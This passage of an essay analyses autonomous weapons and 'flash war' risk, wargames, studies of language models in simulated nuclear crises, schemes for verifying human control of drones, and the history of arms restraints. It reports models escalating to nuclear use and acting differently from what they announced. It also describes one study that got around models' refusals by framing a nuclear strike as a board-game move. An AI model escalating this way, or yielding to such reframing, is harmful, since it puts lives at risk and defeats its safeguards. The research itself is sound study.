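5. Two minutes after the glint, officers in both capitals see what looks like a planned attack by the other side.

Every machine after the first did what its designers intended. The size of the fight depends on how strongly each side replies. Let r_A be the average number of shots A fires for each shot it receives, and r_B the same for B. One exchange, in which B replies to A and A replies to B, multiplies A's fire by r_A × r_B. If both rates are 1.5, an invented value, the multiplier is 2.25. At 20 seconds per exchange, five exchanges turn one shot into a volley of about 58 in less than two minutes. But if B fires only one shot for every two it receives and A's rate stays at 1.5, the multiplier is 0.75, and the firing stops after about four shots from A and two from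 B. One cautious side can therefore stop the spiral, though it receives more fire than it returns.

The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced it to a program set to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace that depended on trading volume but not on price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and traded them back and forth. That raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Prices began to recover after the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

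A war of this kind would be worse than the 2010 crash in some respects. No authority above two navies can pause the shooting for five seconds, and a sinking can't be reversed the way a trade can be cancelled. Buyers returned to the market because shares looked cheap, whereas deaths give governments a reason to go on fighting. But the analogy exaggerates the danger in other respects. Trading programs all operate in one market and act within thousandths of a second, while a boat may need minutes to come within range, carries only a few missiles and can stay away from the other side's boats. Events could move nearly as fast as in 2010 only where forces are already close together, or in cyberspace, where nothing has to travel.

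### Why fear matters as much as malfunction

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) give the example of a weapon mistaking a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. They argue more broadly that rivals' machines would watch each other at close range while running software that nobody has tested together, because neither side will show the other its code. They also expect pressure to attack first, since a state that waits could lose its own swarm before using it.

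Horowitz (2019), in *When Speed Kills*, separates the effect of greater speed from that of weaker human control. A government that expects to lose very quickly has reason to strike early in a crisis, even if all its machines work perfectly. Uncertainty about a rival's software strengthens that reason, because the government can't tell how much time it would have. Forces that can survive a first attack would reduce the fear of losing quickly. A better sensor would not, though it might prevent the accident with the glint.

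Paul Scharre calls a conflict that spirals like the flash crash a "flash war", as Rodriguez explains in introducing her interview with him. She also says that Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if competitors field machines that make bad decisions but make them faster. If speed matters more than judgement in battle, every side could end up with weapons that make worse decisions than the people they replaced.

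No flash war has happened, and the war in Ukraine provides little evidence about whether autonomous drones could start one, because it is already under way. Researchers have therefore had to rely on games to study the risk.

### A wargame with thinking machines

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future where China dominates East Asia and every side has autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan gives a turn-by-turn account. Japan and the United States set their warships' missile defences to fully autonomous during an exercise, and China only watched. On the advice of its AI, China then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans.

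When the blockade failed, China turned to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with casualties. The game's lead designer, Yuna Wong, recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature".

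RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. The turn-by-turn account suggests that misunderstanding and a belief that destroying a machine carries little risk mattered at least as much, and both could cause escalation at human speed too. A single game also can't show how often this would happen. But players changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve, which suggests that a government might hand control to machines during a crisis precisely because doing so looks dangerous. The payoff tables left out this temptation.

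RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China. Even if every state prefers a world in which people decide, each may still do better by letting its own machines decide while other states keep people in control.

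### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers can run many more games with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put early models in charge of eight invented nations. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise the results in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. All five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first, sometimes suddenly. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extreme violence or nuclear weapons.

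That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for using a new AI weapon. After learning that it had misfired and killed members of China's maritime militia, they chose a response. Three OpenAI models played the same game, each simulating whole teams.

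GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. The results are mixed, although Payne, a later researcher, describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the humans. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o made more use of the AI weapon for targeting. The models also behaved much the same whether they were told that their players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. It is also troubling that telling teams the AI weapon was highly accurate, or much less so, had no detectable effect on the experts' choices, although an experiment with 48 teams could miss a small effect.

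Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models that are now obsolete, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action from a menu running from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After one side took a nuclear-level action, a category that included threats, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

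Time pressure mattered a great deal for GPT-5.2. It seldom used nuclear weapons in open-ended games and lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. A deadline differs from fighting at machine speed, and Payne couldn't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, a model that seems cautious in a test without a deadline may not be cautious when it is about to lose.

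All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulation. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions this rule. Accidents in the game could only escalate the conflict, whereas a real malfunction may also stop a weapon from firing.

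Slightly newer models looked more restrained in a different test. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

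The contrast with Payne's 95 per cent is smaller than it looks, because his figure is a share of games and the other is a share of single answers. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 47 per cent of games would include it. Repetition could therefore explain part of the difference, and the design of the games may explain much of the rest.

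### Whether games say anything about real weapons

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, simulated a crisis between two nuclear powers. The AI players avoided war when they set their own aims, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. The cause remains uncertain because each version was run only a few times and players wrote their own moves instead of picking from a menu, as in Payne's games. But a government might get very different advice if it tells an AI adviser to win a crisis than if it asks the adviser to end one.

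Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame models' failure to de-escalate on the texts they learn from. Strategists have written far more about threats than about how to accept defeat, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. The wording of a test also affects how models respond. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so it presented the choice as a move in a board game in which launching was always the best way to win.

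A more basic problem is that the boats in the strait would run software that recognises objects and follows rules about when to fire, not a language model. Experiments with chatbots provide little evidence about how two such systems would interact, and none about the speed of the fight. They are more relevant to headquarters, where commanders may ask a model what to do next. Payne told Axios, in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that armed forces already use such models to support decisions.

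Models can give inconsistent advice regardless of how aggressive they are. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. A commander who tested a model once would learn little about what it would recommend in a crisis, and a rival would know even less.

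### How autonomy could make peace more stable

Governments may be less likely to retaliate for the loss of a machine than for the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In RAND's game, the violence also became much worse once people had died.

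This is a good argument for uncrewed weapons, but operators on the ground were controlling the American drone, so a state can have most of this benefit without removing human control. The prospect of losing only machines may also encourage attacks, as it seems to have done in the RAND game.

Autonomy could help where frightened people shoot too soon. A sailor who sees a missile coming may have to fire or die, but a machine can wait until something has hit it. The crew of the USS Vincennes fired under that kind of fear. Commanders could program a force to return fewer shots than it receives, and software would follow that order more consistently than terrified sailors. It is less certain that they would, since a commander who expects to lose the whole swarm in the first minute will not want it to wait.

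Armed forces could also program limits into their machines, as American stock exchanges did when they introduced automatic pauses for individual shares after the flash crash. A boat might fire at most twice before contacting a person, and never at a crewed ship. A limit on how many shots each shot can provoke ends the fight however fast the machines are, while slowing them down only gives people more time. An enemy who learns the limit can exploit it, for example by sending a third boat after the second shot. A state with many cheap boats could accept that risk more easily than a state that relies on a few expensive ones.

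Some limits would be useful even if only one side adopted them. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that after a wargame, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the United States to lead on rules to prevent collisions between uncrewed vehicles, even if China doesn't agree to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the 1972 agreement under which the American and Soviet navies tried to avoid dangerous encounters. Neither idea requires a person to approve every shot, so a state could accept both and still remove humans from much of the fighting.

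### Wanting the enemy to keep its humans

Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the best form of arms control might be for each state to insist that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems. They argue that a machine which pursues military objectives without compassion would be more dangerous than an adversary's officers, even if those officers can't be trusted.

They call the idea counterintuitive, but in both payoff tables a state always does better if its rival keeps humans in control. If state A wants its rival B to keep officers in control because they slow B down, B has no reason to agree. If A instead wants someone in B's headquarters who can doubt a false alarm, answer the telephone and order a halt, B benefits too, because it doesn't want an accidental war either. An agreement is much more likely to last if it protects this second kind of control. B would still ask A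 to accept the same limit, so both sides would face the disadvantages of restraint.

A state would not always prefer its enemy to use humans rather than machines. The Vincennes's software had recognised the Iranian airliner, but its crew had not. A state therefore has little reason to want an enemy human identifying aircraft, at least where the machine is more accurate. It has much more reason to want a human making decisions that widen a fight, such as whether to attack the first crewed ship or the first target on land.

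The United States and China would probably both be worse off if they removed human control over their military AI. They are at peace, and an accidental clash could harm them far more than either would gain from weapons that the other also had. Russia and Ukraine are already fighting, so a mistaken attack at the front would add little to the harm of a war that kills people every day. Given its losses, Russia may even prefer that both sides remove humans there. But Russia also patrols the Baltic close to NATO's ships and aircraft, where it has as much reason as NATO to want a person on the other side who can call off an attack.

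## Could states check that a rival keeps humans in control?

The United States and China might both gain from keeping humans in control, but each would want to know whether the other was doing so. In nuclear arms control, governments could count weapons because a long-range missile needs a silo, a submarine or a large launcher. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) notes that the treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 relied on satellites, on-site inspections, data from test flights and agreed counting rules. Counting drones reveals much less about human control, because a drone that waits for a person's approval can look identical to one that doesn't.

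### The same drone with different software

A remotely controlled weapon may already be able to find, track and rank targets by itself, and need a person only to give the signal to attack. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warned that making such a weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) says that autonomy might be "just a setting" on a remotely operated weapon.

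Inspectors could read the software, but armed forces would find that far too intrusive, because an enemy who knew how a drone recognises a tank could build better decoys. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) adds that a state could pass an inspection and upload a different version soon afterwards. He considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control for AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for technical solutions.

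A state's breakout time, meaning how long it would need to remove human control once it decided to, may be very short. Building many more missiles takes years and is hard to hide from satellites, but removing humans may only require sending new code to drones the state already owns, perhaps in a single night. Even a perfect inspection would therefore reveal little about what those drones will do a week later.

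A ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be much easier to check than a rule requiring human control, since inspectors could look for guns, bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But about 40 countries already had armed uncrewed aircraft in 2024, and Altmann doesn't expect them to give these up soon. He and Gubrud instead propose checking after an attack whether a human controlled it.

### Sealed records of each attack

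Their scheme works as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. Software computes a "hash" of this record, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A "glass box", a recorder whose design is public, stores the hash with the time of the command to attack.
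4. The station sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the hashes periodically, while the state keeps the records.
6. Later, the inspectors ask for the record of a particular attack and compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record.

The command must come before the shot, and the code stored on the weapon shows that it was in contact with the station. The hashes reveal no secrets, even if stolen, but the full records would show how operators choose targets and how well their sensors work. Altmann would therefore let states withhold the records for months, though probably not much longer than a year.

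If one per cent of the recorded attacks lacked a genuine approval, inspectors who opened 300 records at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But a cheating state could leave its autonomous drones out of the scheme. Inspectors would then have to learn of an attack by those drones from someone else before they could ask for the missing record. The scheme is therefore better for clearing honest states than for catching cheats, which is still valuable because a false accusation could lead the accuser to give up human control of its own weapons.

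One-way drones are also hard to check because the strike destroys their glass box. Altmann proposes that they send their data to the control station before they strike, but this leaves no separate record on the weapon to compare with the station's. If jamming cuts the link after the pilot has locked on to a target, the station's record also stops there.

The records could show how long each person looked before approving, which no other proposal would reveal. An authentic video of someone pressing a button every two seconds would be evidence that humans were in control in name only. Gubrud and Altmann also want commanders to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment. Few armed forces that use software such as Maven could meet that standard.

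### Counting operators and listening for signals

Some signs of autonomy are visible from outside. Altmann suggests that inspectors should demand records when a force reacts too quickly for a person, or when a swarm splits into more independent groups than its operators could plausibly control. For example, if 600 drones attacked 600 moving vehicles within a minute and the attacker was known to have 20 control stations, each station would have had two seconds per target.

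The victim's sensors could detect this within hours, without the attacker's consent. However, operators might have programmed the drones' routes or locked them on to their targets beforehand. Kallenborn therefore thinks it is stronger evidence if a large group of drones changes its behaviour in response to unexpected events. A small or slow attack would raise no suspicion.

Inspectors need a count of the control stations to judge how many operators are plausible. Armed forces would resist providing it, especially if they also had to reveal the stations' locations, since Russia's Rubicon unit already hunts Ukrainian drone pilots. A state could also employ hundreds of people who approve everything. Checking that every drone has a radio receiver is less intrusive but proves little, because the software can ignore the receiver.

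### What recovered drones can establish

Kallenborn points out that a drone that cannot receive commands probably operated autonomously. The presence of a receiver is much weaker evidence that a human was in control. A drone without a specialised AI chip probably cannot choose targets, but finding a chip does not show that the drone chose its own, because it may use the chip only for terminal guidance.

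The Russian drones that Ukraine recovered in Zaporizhzhia show how investigators can combine such clues. The missing antennas ruled out steering by radio but did not show that software chose the target, because a cruise missile can also reach coordinates selected by a person without a radio link. The Insider therefore calls the missing antennas only one indication of autonomy. The rest of the evidence came from the small computer, which held terrain images for navigation and the code for recognising targets.

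This evidence shows what the drones could do, but not what the fatal one detected in its last seconds. The investigators were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that nobody had encrypted their computers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine has found the same type of computer in four families of Russian weapons, so investigators know what to look for. But Russia could encrypt the next version, make it destroy itself, or add a useless antenna for a few dollars.

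A small trial might stay secret, but use on a scale that affects the war would still be difficult to hide. If one drone in a hundred comes down intact and readable, a force that launches ten has about a 10 per cent chance of leaving such a drone behind, and a force that launches 300 has a 95 per cent chance. Investigators also don't need the other state's permission, and examining the wreckage exposes only the secrets in weapons that state has already lost. But this method doesn't work between countries at peace, because there is no wreckage to study.

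### Limits on size, chips and computing power

States could agree on limits that inspectors can measure. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists size, weight and payload among the possibilities. An inspector with a scale could check these and would learn few secrets. European states used to exchange photographs and weights of their tanks under a treaty on conventional forces. But a weight limit would have to cover remotely piloted drones as well as autonomous ones, because the two look the same. It would also have to be very low, because even a light quadcopter can kill people.

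A ban on AI chips in weapons would limit autonomy more directly. But it would also stop most terminal guidance, which neither Russia nor Ukraine is likely to give up. The ban would also be hard to enforce, because the computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones belongs to a product range that starts at $249 and is easy to buy second-hand.

Many newer proposals concern the training of very large AI models, which requires data centres that satellites can see. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes that, with substantial preparation, checking such projects need be no harder than it was in nuclear arms control. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, some of which set a computing-power threshold. These methods could help with the large models that advise headquarters, but they would do little about a drone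 that runs a small program on a cheap computer. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that satellites and energy-use data are poor at revealing violations in software.

### Newer ways to trust the electronics

Several researchers have tried to make software easier to check. *AI Verification*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests inspecting only the parts of a weapon that control the use of force. If inspectors find that AI cannot control those parts, the rest of the weapon can stay secret. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the installed code on their next visit, but they wouldn't know what had run between visits.

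A recorder inside the weapon could fill that gap if both sides trusted it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026), which covers AI agents in general, compares a log written by the operator's own software to a logbook kept by an aircraft's crew. A flight recorder is more credible because the manufacturer seals it and independent investigators read it. Building the glass boxes this way would make it harder for a state to seal a false record and submit it later. But it would be hard to find a manufacturer both sides trust. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to put a sealed device from the other's industry inside its weapons, since it might contain a transmitter or a hidden off switch.

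Mathematical proofs could show that a particular program produced a particular result without revealing the program. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which one such proof for a mid-sized language model took 803 seconds on a data-centre chip. A drone's recognition software is much smaller, and a state could produce the proof after the attack. Even so, the proof would confirm only that the approved program had run, and the drone might also have carried another program.

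*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes controls built into the weapon itself. When a weapon regains a lost communications link, the system would record each verdict under the name of the officer who approved the plan. This could make it easier to hold someone responsible. But approving a plan is different from approving a strike, so a weapon could pass the check even if no human approved its strikes. The system would also miss the verdicts of a drone that loses its link and then explodes on its target, because the link would never return.

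Küsters and Conradie consider building a standard layer of constraints into military AI and having a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency audit it. They concede that a state could disable the layer after the audit. They also suggest that developers publish tests of how their models behave in a crisis, but a developer can stage the results. In both cases, an honest state and a cheating one may produce the same evidence, so a rival could not use it to tell them apart.

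### Is restraint worthwhile if nobody can check it?

Küsters and Conradie argue that Western limits on military AI make strategic sense only alongside commitments that others can verify. A rival that cannot check a promise has no reason to change its own behaviour. The state that keeps the promise then fights more slowly and gets nothing in return. Verification can be imperfect, as long as it distinguishes honest states from cheats often enough to deter cheating.

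This argument applies only where human control is a military burden. Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that avoiding errors saves munitions and protects a country's reputation, and they insist that the duty to spare civilians doesn't depend on the enemy's conduct. Their strategic argument is therefore most persuasive for missions such as deep strikes under jamming.

Some arms rules have also worked without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, though neither has any procedure for checking compliance. AMC Insights (2026) adds that the treaty against cluster munitions has damaged the reputation of countries that use them. Violations of these rules are visible because doctors can recognise the wounds and villagers find unexploded bomblets. But a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as one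 killed by a piloted drone, so the risk of exposure can deter a government only if someone recovers the weapon and the government cares about being exposed. Bans without formal verification can also fail, as states have notoriously violated the one on biological weapons.

Better verification might not win over every opponent of arms control. Altmann says governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for rejecting it. After the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, partly over verification, the National Academies published two studies of the technical issues, but the United States still hasn't ratified the treaty. More generally, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where none exists, according to War on the Rocks.

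### How quickly states could find out

In the repeated game, a government had less reason to cheat if its rival would notice sooner. In the known and suspected cases so far, discovery took between three months and two years.

| Weapon | First reported use or test | Evidence emerged | Source of the evidence | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2 in Libya (autonomy disputed) | March 2020 | March 2021 | UN experts | 1 year |
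| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut | Mid-2024 | June 2026 | The manufacturer | 2 years |
| Russian V2U loitering munition | February 2025 | June 2025 | Ukrainian examination of a drone | 4 months |
| Russian Molniya drones over Zaporizhzhia | May 2026 | August 2026 | Wreckage and radio silence | 3 months |

Intelligence services may have known earlier, since Meduza notes that Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the fatal strike in July. With the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs, detecting cheating after three months instead of two years lowers the discount factor needed for restraint from 0.71 to about 0.06, provided that cheating cannot decide the war before it is detected.

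The two shortest delays came from captured weapons, so a neutral laboratory that both sides trusted to examine wreckage would probably help most during a war. Sealed records would be slower because states hold back the video. But inspectors could check the time stamps within days, and if a shot had no earlier command, they would have grounds to demand the rest of the record. The drawback is that the time stamps would reveal when and how often a force attacks.

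In peacetime, states would have to watch for signs that a rival was preparing to remove human control. Gubrud and Altmann expect that effective autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which would be hard to hide, and they want soldiers and citizens to have a duty to report violations. Observers at exercises might notice a large programme, but the small test near Bakhmut stayed secret until the manufacturer described it. An engineer in Russia or China would take a much greater risk by speaking out.

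Early detection also helps less when breakout is quick. Hardware locks could slow it. Gubrud and Altmann propose giving operators and commanders physical keys without which the weapon doesn't work. Suppose technicians need an hour to bypass the lock on one drone. For 100,000 drones, 500 technicians working eight hours a day would need 25 days, which might give a rival time to respond. But a country that can build 16,000 small drones a day, as Ukraine is expected to, could make 100,000 new ones without locks in less than a week. The locks would cause a longer delay for large aircraft and warships, which take months or years to replace.

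## Have comparable restraints on weapons lasted?

Governments have tried to restrain weapons for centuries, usually without inspectors and sometimes during a war. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, review restraints from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to the treaty against cluster munitions. They count a restraint, whether a treaty or an unwritten understanding, as successful only if it changed what states did. The record also contains evidence on whether rivals copy the first state to break a rule, which had to be assumed in the payoff tables.

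### Submarines and merchant ships

Under the traditional law of the sea, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop and search a merchant ship and bring the crew to safety before sinking it. A 1936 protocol confirmed that submarines had to do the same, and it did not normally count lifeboats as a safe place. Submarines could hardly comply, because they lose their main advantage, concealment, when they surface to give a warning, and they have no room for another ship's crew.

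The rule had already failed in the First World War. German submarines mostly obeyed it until February 1915, when Germany answered a British blockade by declaring a war zone around the British Isles. In May a submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them Americans. Under pressure from the United States, then a powerful neutral country, Germany ordered its captains in August not to sink passenger ships without warning. This partial restraint lasted about 17 months, with intermittent attacks on merchant ships, until Germany dropped its limits in January 1917 in the hope of breaking the stalemate. The United States declared war that April.

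Britain had meanwhile made the rule more dangerous to obey. It began arming merchant ships in 1913 and assured the Americans that these ships would never fire first, but it instructed their captains to fire on any submarine that was clearly pursuing them with hostile intent.

The rule broke down faster in the Second World War. German submariners at first tried to follow the spirit of the 1936 protocol. But British merchant ships reported the position of any submarine they saw, and on 1 October 1939 the Admiralty announced that it had ordered them to ram submarines if possible, according to the Nuremberg judgment, reproduced by the history site PHDN. In May 1940 the Admiralty announced an order to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. The United States gave up the rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*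 records that the head of the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare at 5.52 p.m. on 7 December 1941.

The US Navy was already planning unrestricted submarine warfare before Japan attacked, as the Naval Submarine League recounts, so retaliation doesn't explain the American order. In 1935 Hyman Rickover, then a lieutenant, argued in a naval journal that the rules were impractical and that navies would abandon them whatever the treaties required. Years of training didn't preserve the rule either. Wisecup (2010), in *Execute Against Japan*, notes that many American submarine commanders had expected to be "hunted down" if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning, and one message from Washington reversed this. As in a prisoner's dilemma, the United States stood to gain from breaking the rule whatever Japan's submarines did, because Japan depended on imports by sea.

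The Allies' own conduct then made the rule hard to enforce. The Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the protocol. But PHDN's text shows that the judges left those violations out of his sentence, citing the Skagerrak order and an American admiral's statement that the US Navy had fought the same way in the Pacific.

### Bombing cities

Governments worried about air attack before aeroplanes existed. In 1899 they banned dropping projectiles from balloons for five years. In 1907 they renewed the ban and prohibited attacks on undefended towns by any means. A German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège a month after the First World War began.

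When the Second World War broke out, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their opponents also held back. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Warsaw immediately, arguing that the city had defences and so was not "undefended". Poland could do little in return and made only one raid, on a German factory.

Germany held back for almost a year against Britain, which had a large bomber force. Hitler told his commanders not to start an air war with Britain, and later reserved any decision on terror bombing for himself. Both sides loosened their limits in steps. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 civilians in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then extended its raids from ships to railways, oil plants and factories, using bombers too inaccurate to avoid hitting nearby streets.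 On 24 August several German crews got lost at night and bombed central London. Britain responded by bombing Berlin, and Germany launched the Blitz.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the bombing of cities on accident, miscalculation and anger, with each side believing that it was only retaliating. They don't think either government suddenly decided that it would gain from destroying the other's cities. Permitted targets stood so close to forbidden ones that a navigation error looked like a change of policy. A government whose autonomous weapon strays into a city could face the same problem, and might have no recording to support its claim that this was an accident.

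### Poison gas

The 1899 conference also banned projectiles that spread poison gas. At Ypres on 22 April 1915, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. Germany maintained that canisters were not projectiles. It may have acted partly from fear of a French gas shell described in American newspaper reports that turned out to be wrong. Britain used chlorine in the same way five months later, at Loos. By the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than one per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

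The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of gas in war, although many governments declared that they would stop observing it if an enemy used gas against them. Italy, which had ratified the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. The major European powers each had large stocks of gas but used almost none on the battlefield in the Second World War. This restraint protected only those who could retaliate; Germany still murdered people in gas chambers during the Holocaust.

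The ban on chemical weapons became stronger after 1945. A 1993 convention required states to destroy them, and by 2022 inspectors had verified that 99 per cent of the declared stocks had been destroyed. Yet Iraq used gas heavily against Iran in the 1980s, and the Syrian government used it on its own people before and after joining the convention. In Ethiopia, China and Syria, the attacker did not have to fear retaliation with gas. If military AI follows the same pattern, a state might first remove human control in a war against rebels or a weak neighbour that has no autonomous weapons.

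### Blinding lasers and nuclear weapons

Two restraints have not yet failed. One is a 1995 protocol to the CCW that bans lasers designed to blind people permanently. Scharre and Lamberth judge that it has worked remarkably well, though they admit it is not obvious why blinding a soldier should be worse than killing one. But an army gives up little by complying, because the protocol still allows "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. The ban also defines the prohibited lasers by their purpose, so new designs do not easily make it obsolete.

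Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although nuclear weapons are highly effective and no treaty that the nuclear powers have joined bans their use outright. These 81 years are only limited evidence that the restraint will last. If the chance of use had been the same every year, the record would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a yearly chance above about 3.6 per cent. At a yearly chance of 3.6 per cent, the chance of another 30 years without use would be about one in three.

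### Landmines and cluster munitions

The treaty against antipersonnel mines looked just as secure until five members left. It took effect in 1999, and no member left for the first 26 years. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left at the end of 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five border Russia, which never joined.

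Poland's government argued that humanitarian limits create a dangerous asymmetry with an aggressor (UNN, *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*). A Polish legislator pointed out that almost three million Ukrainian mines had slowed the Russian columns in 2022. Roman Kostenko, the secretary of the Ukrainian parliament's security committee, said that Ukraine could not stay bound while its enemy had no restrictions (Último Segundo, *A volta das minas terrestres*, 2026). The Ottawa Convention does not let a member at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends. Ukraine nevertheless declared the treaty suspended in July 2025 and has since produced and used mines, including some delivered by drones.

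These governments have made concrete plans to acquire mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, and Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Shortly before Poland's exit took effect, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said the country would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat, Reuters reported.

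American restraint, which had grown without a treaty, has also weakened. The Biden administration sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 (BNN Bloomberg's *Ukraine and five other countries leaving Canada-led treaty that banned landmines* (2025)), and the Trump administration reversed earlier limits on their use. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* cites visual evidence that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines, which the treaty doesn't cover, in or near populated areas of Iran in March 2026.

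The withdrawals show that a long record without exits can understate the risk of future ones. By early 2025 the treaty had built up well over 3,000 member-years (one country belonging for one year) without an exit. Treating those years as independent trials would have put each member's chance of leaving below one in a thousand a year, or at most about one exit every six years among 164 members. Instead, five members left in about eight weeks because all five felt the same threat.

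So far only Russia's neighbours have left the treaty. Simone Wisotzki, a German peace researcher, fears that other members will also leave if they face an equally extreme situation. But Lebanon has joined during a conflict, and the treaty still has 162 members.

The treaty against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, shows a sharper divide between members and non-members. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any member since states adopted the treaty in 2008, and Lithuania is the only member to have left. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Thailand and Myanmar, which are outside the treaty, used the weapons in the year to mid-2026. The Straits Times' *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by war in Ukraine* reports evidence of new production in nine countries. Members of a treaty on human control could likewise comply, but without Russia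 and the United States it could have little effect on the states most tempted to remove that control.

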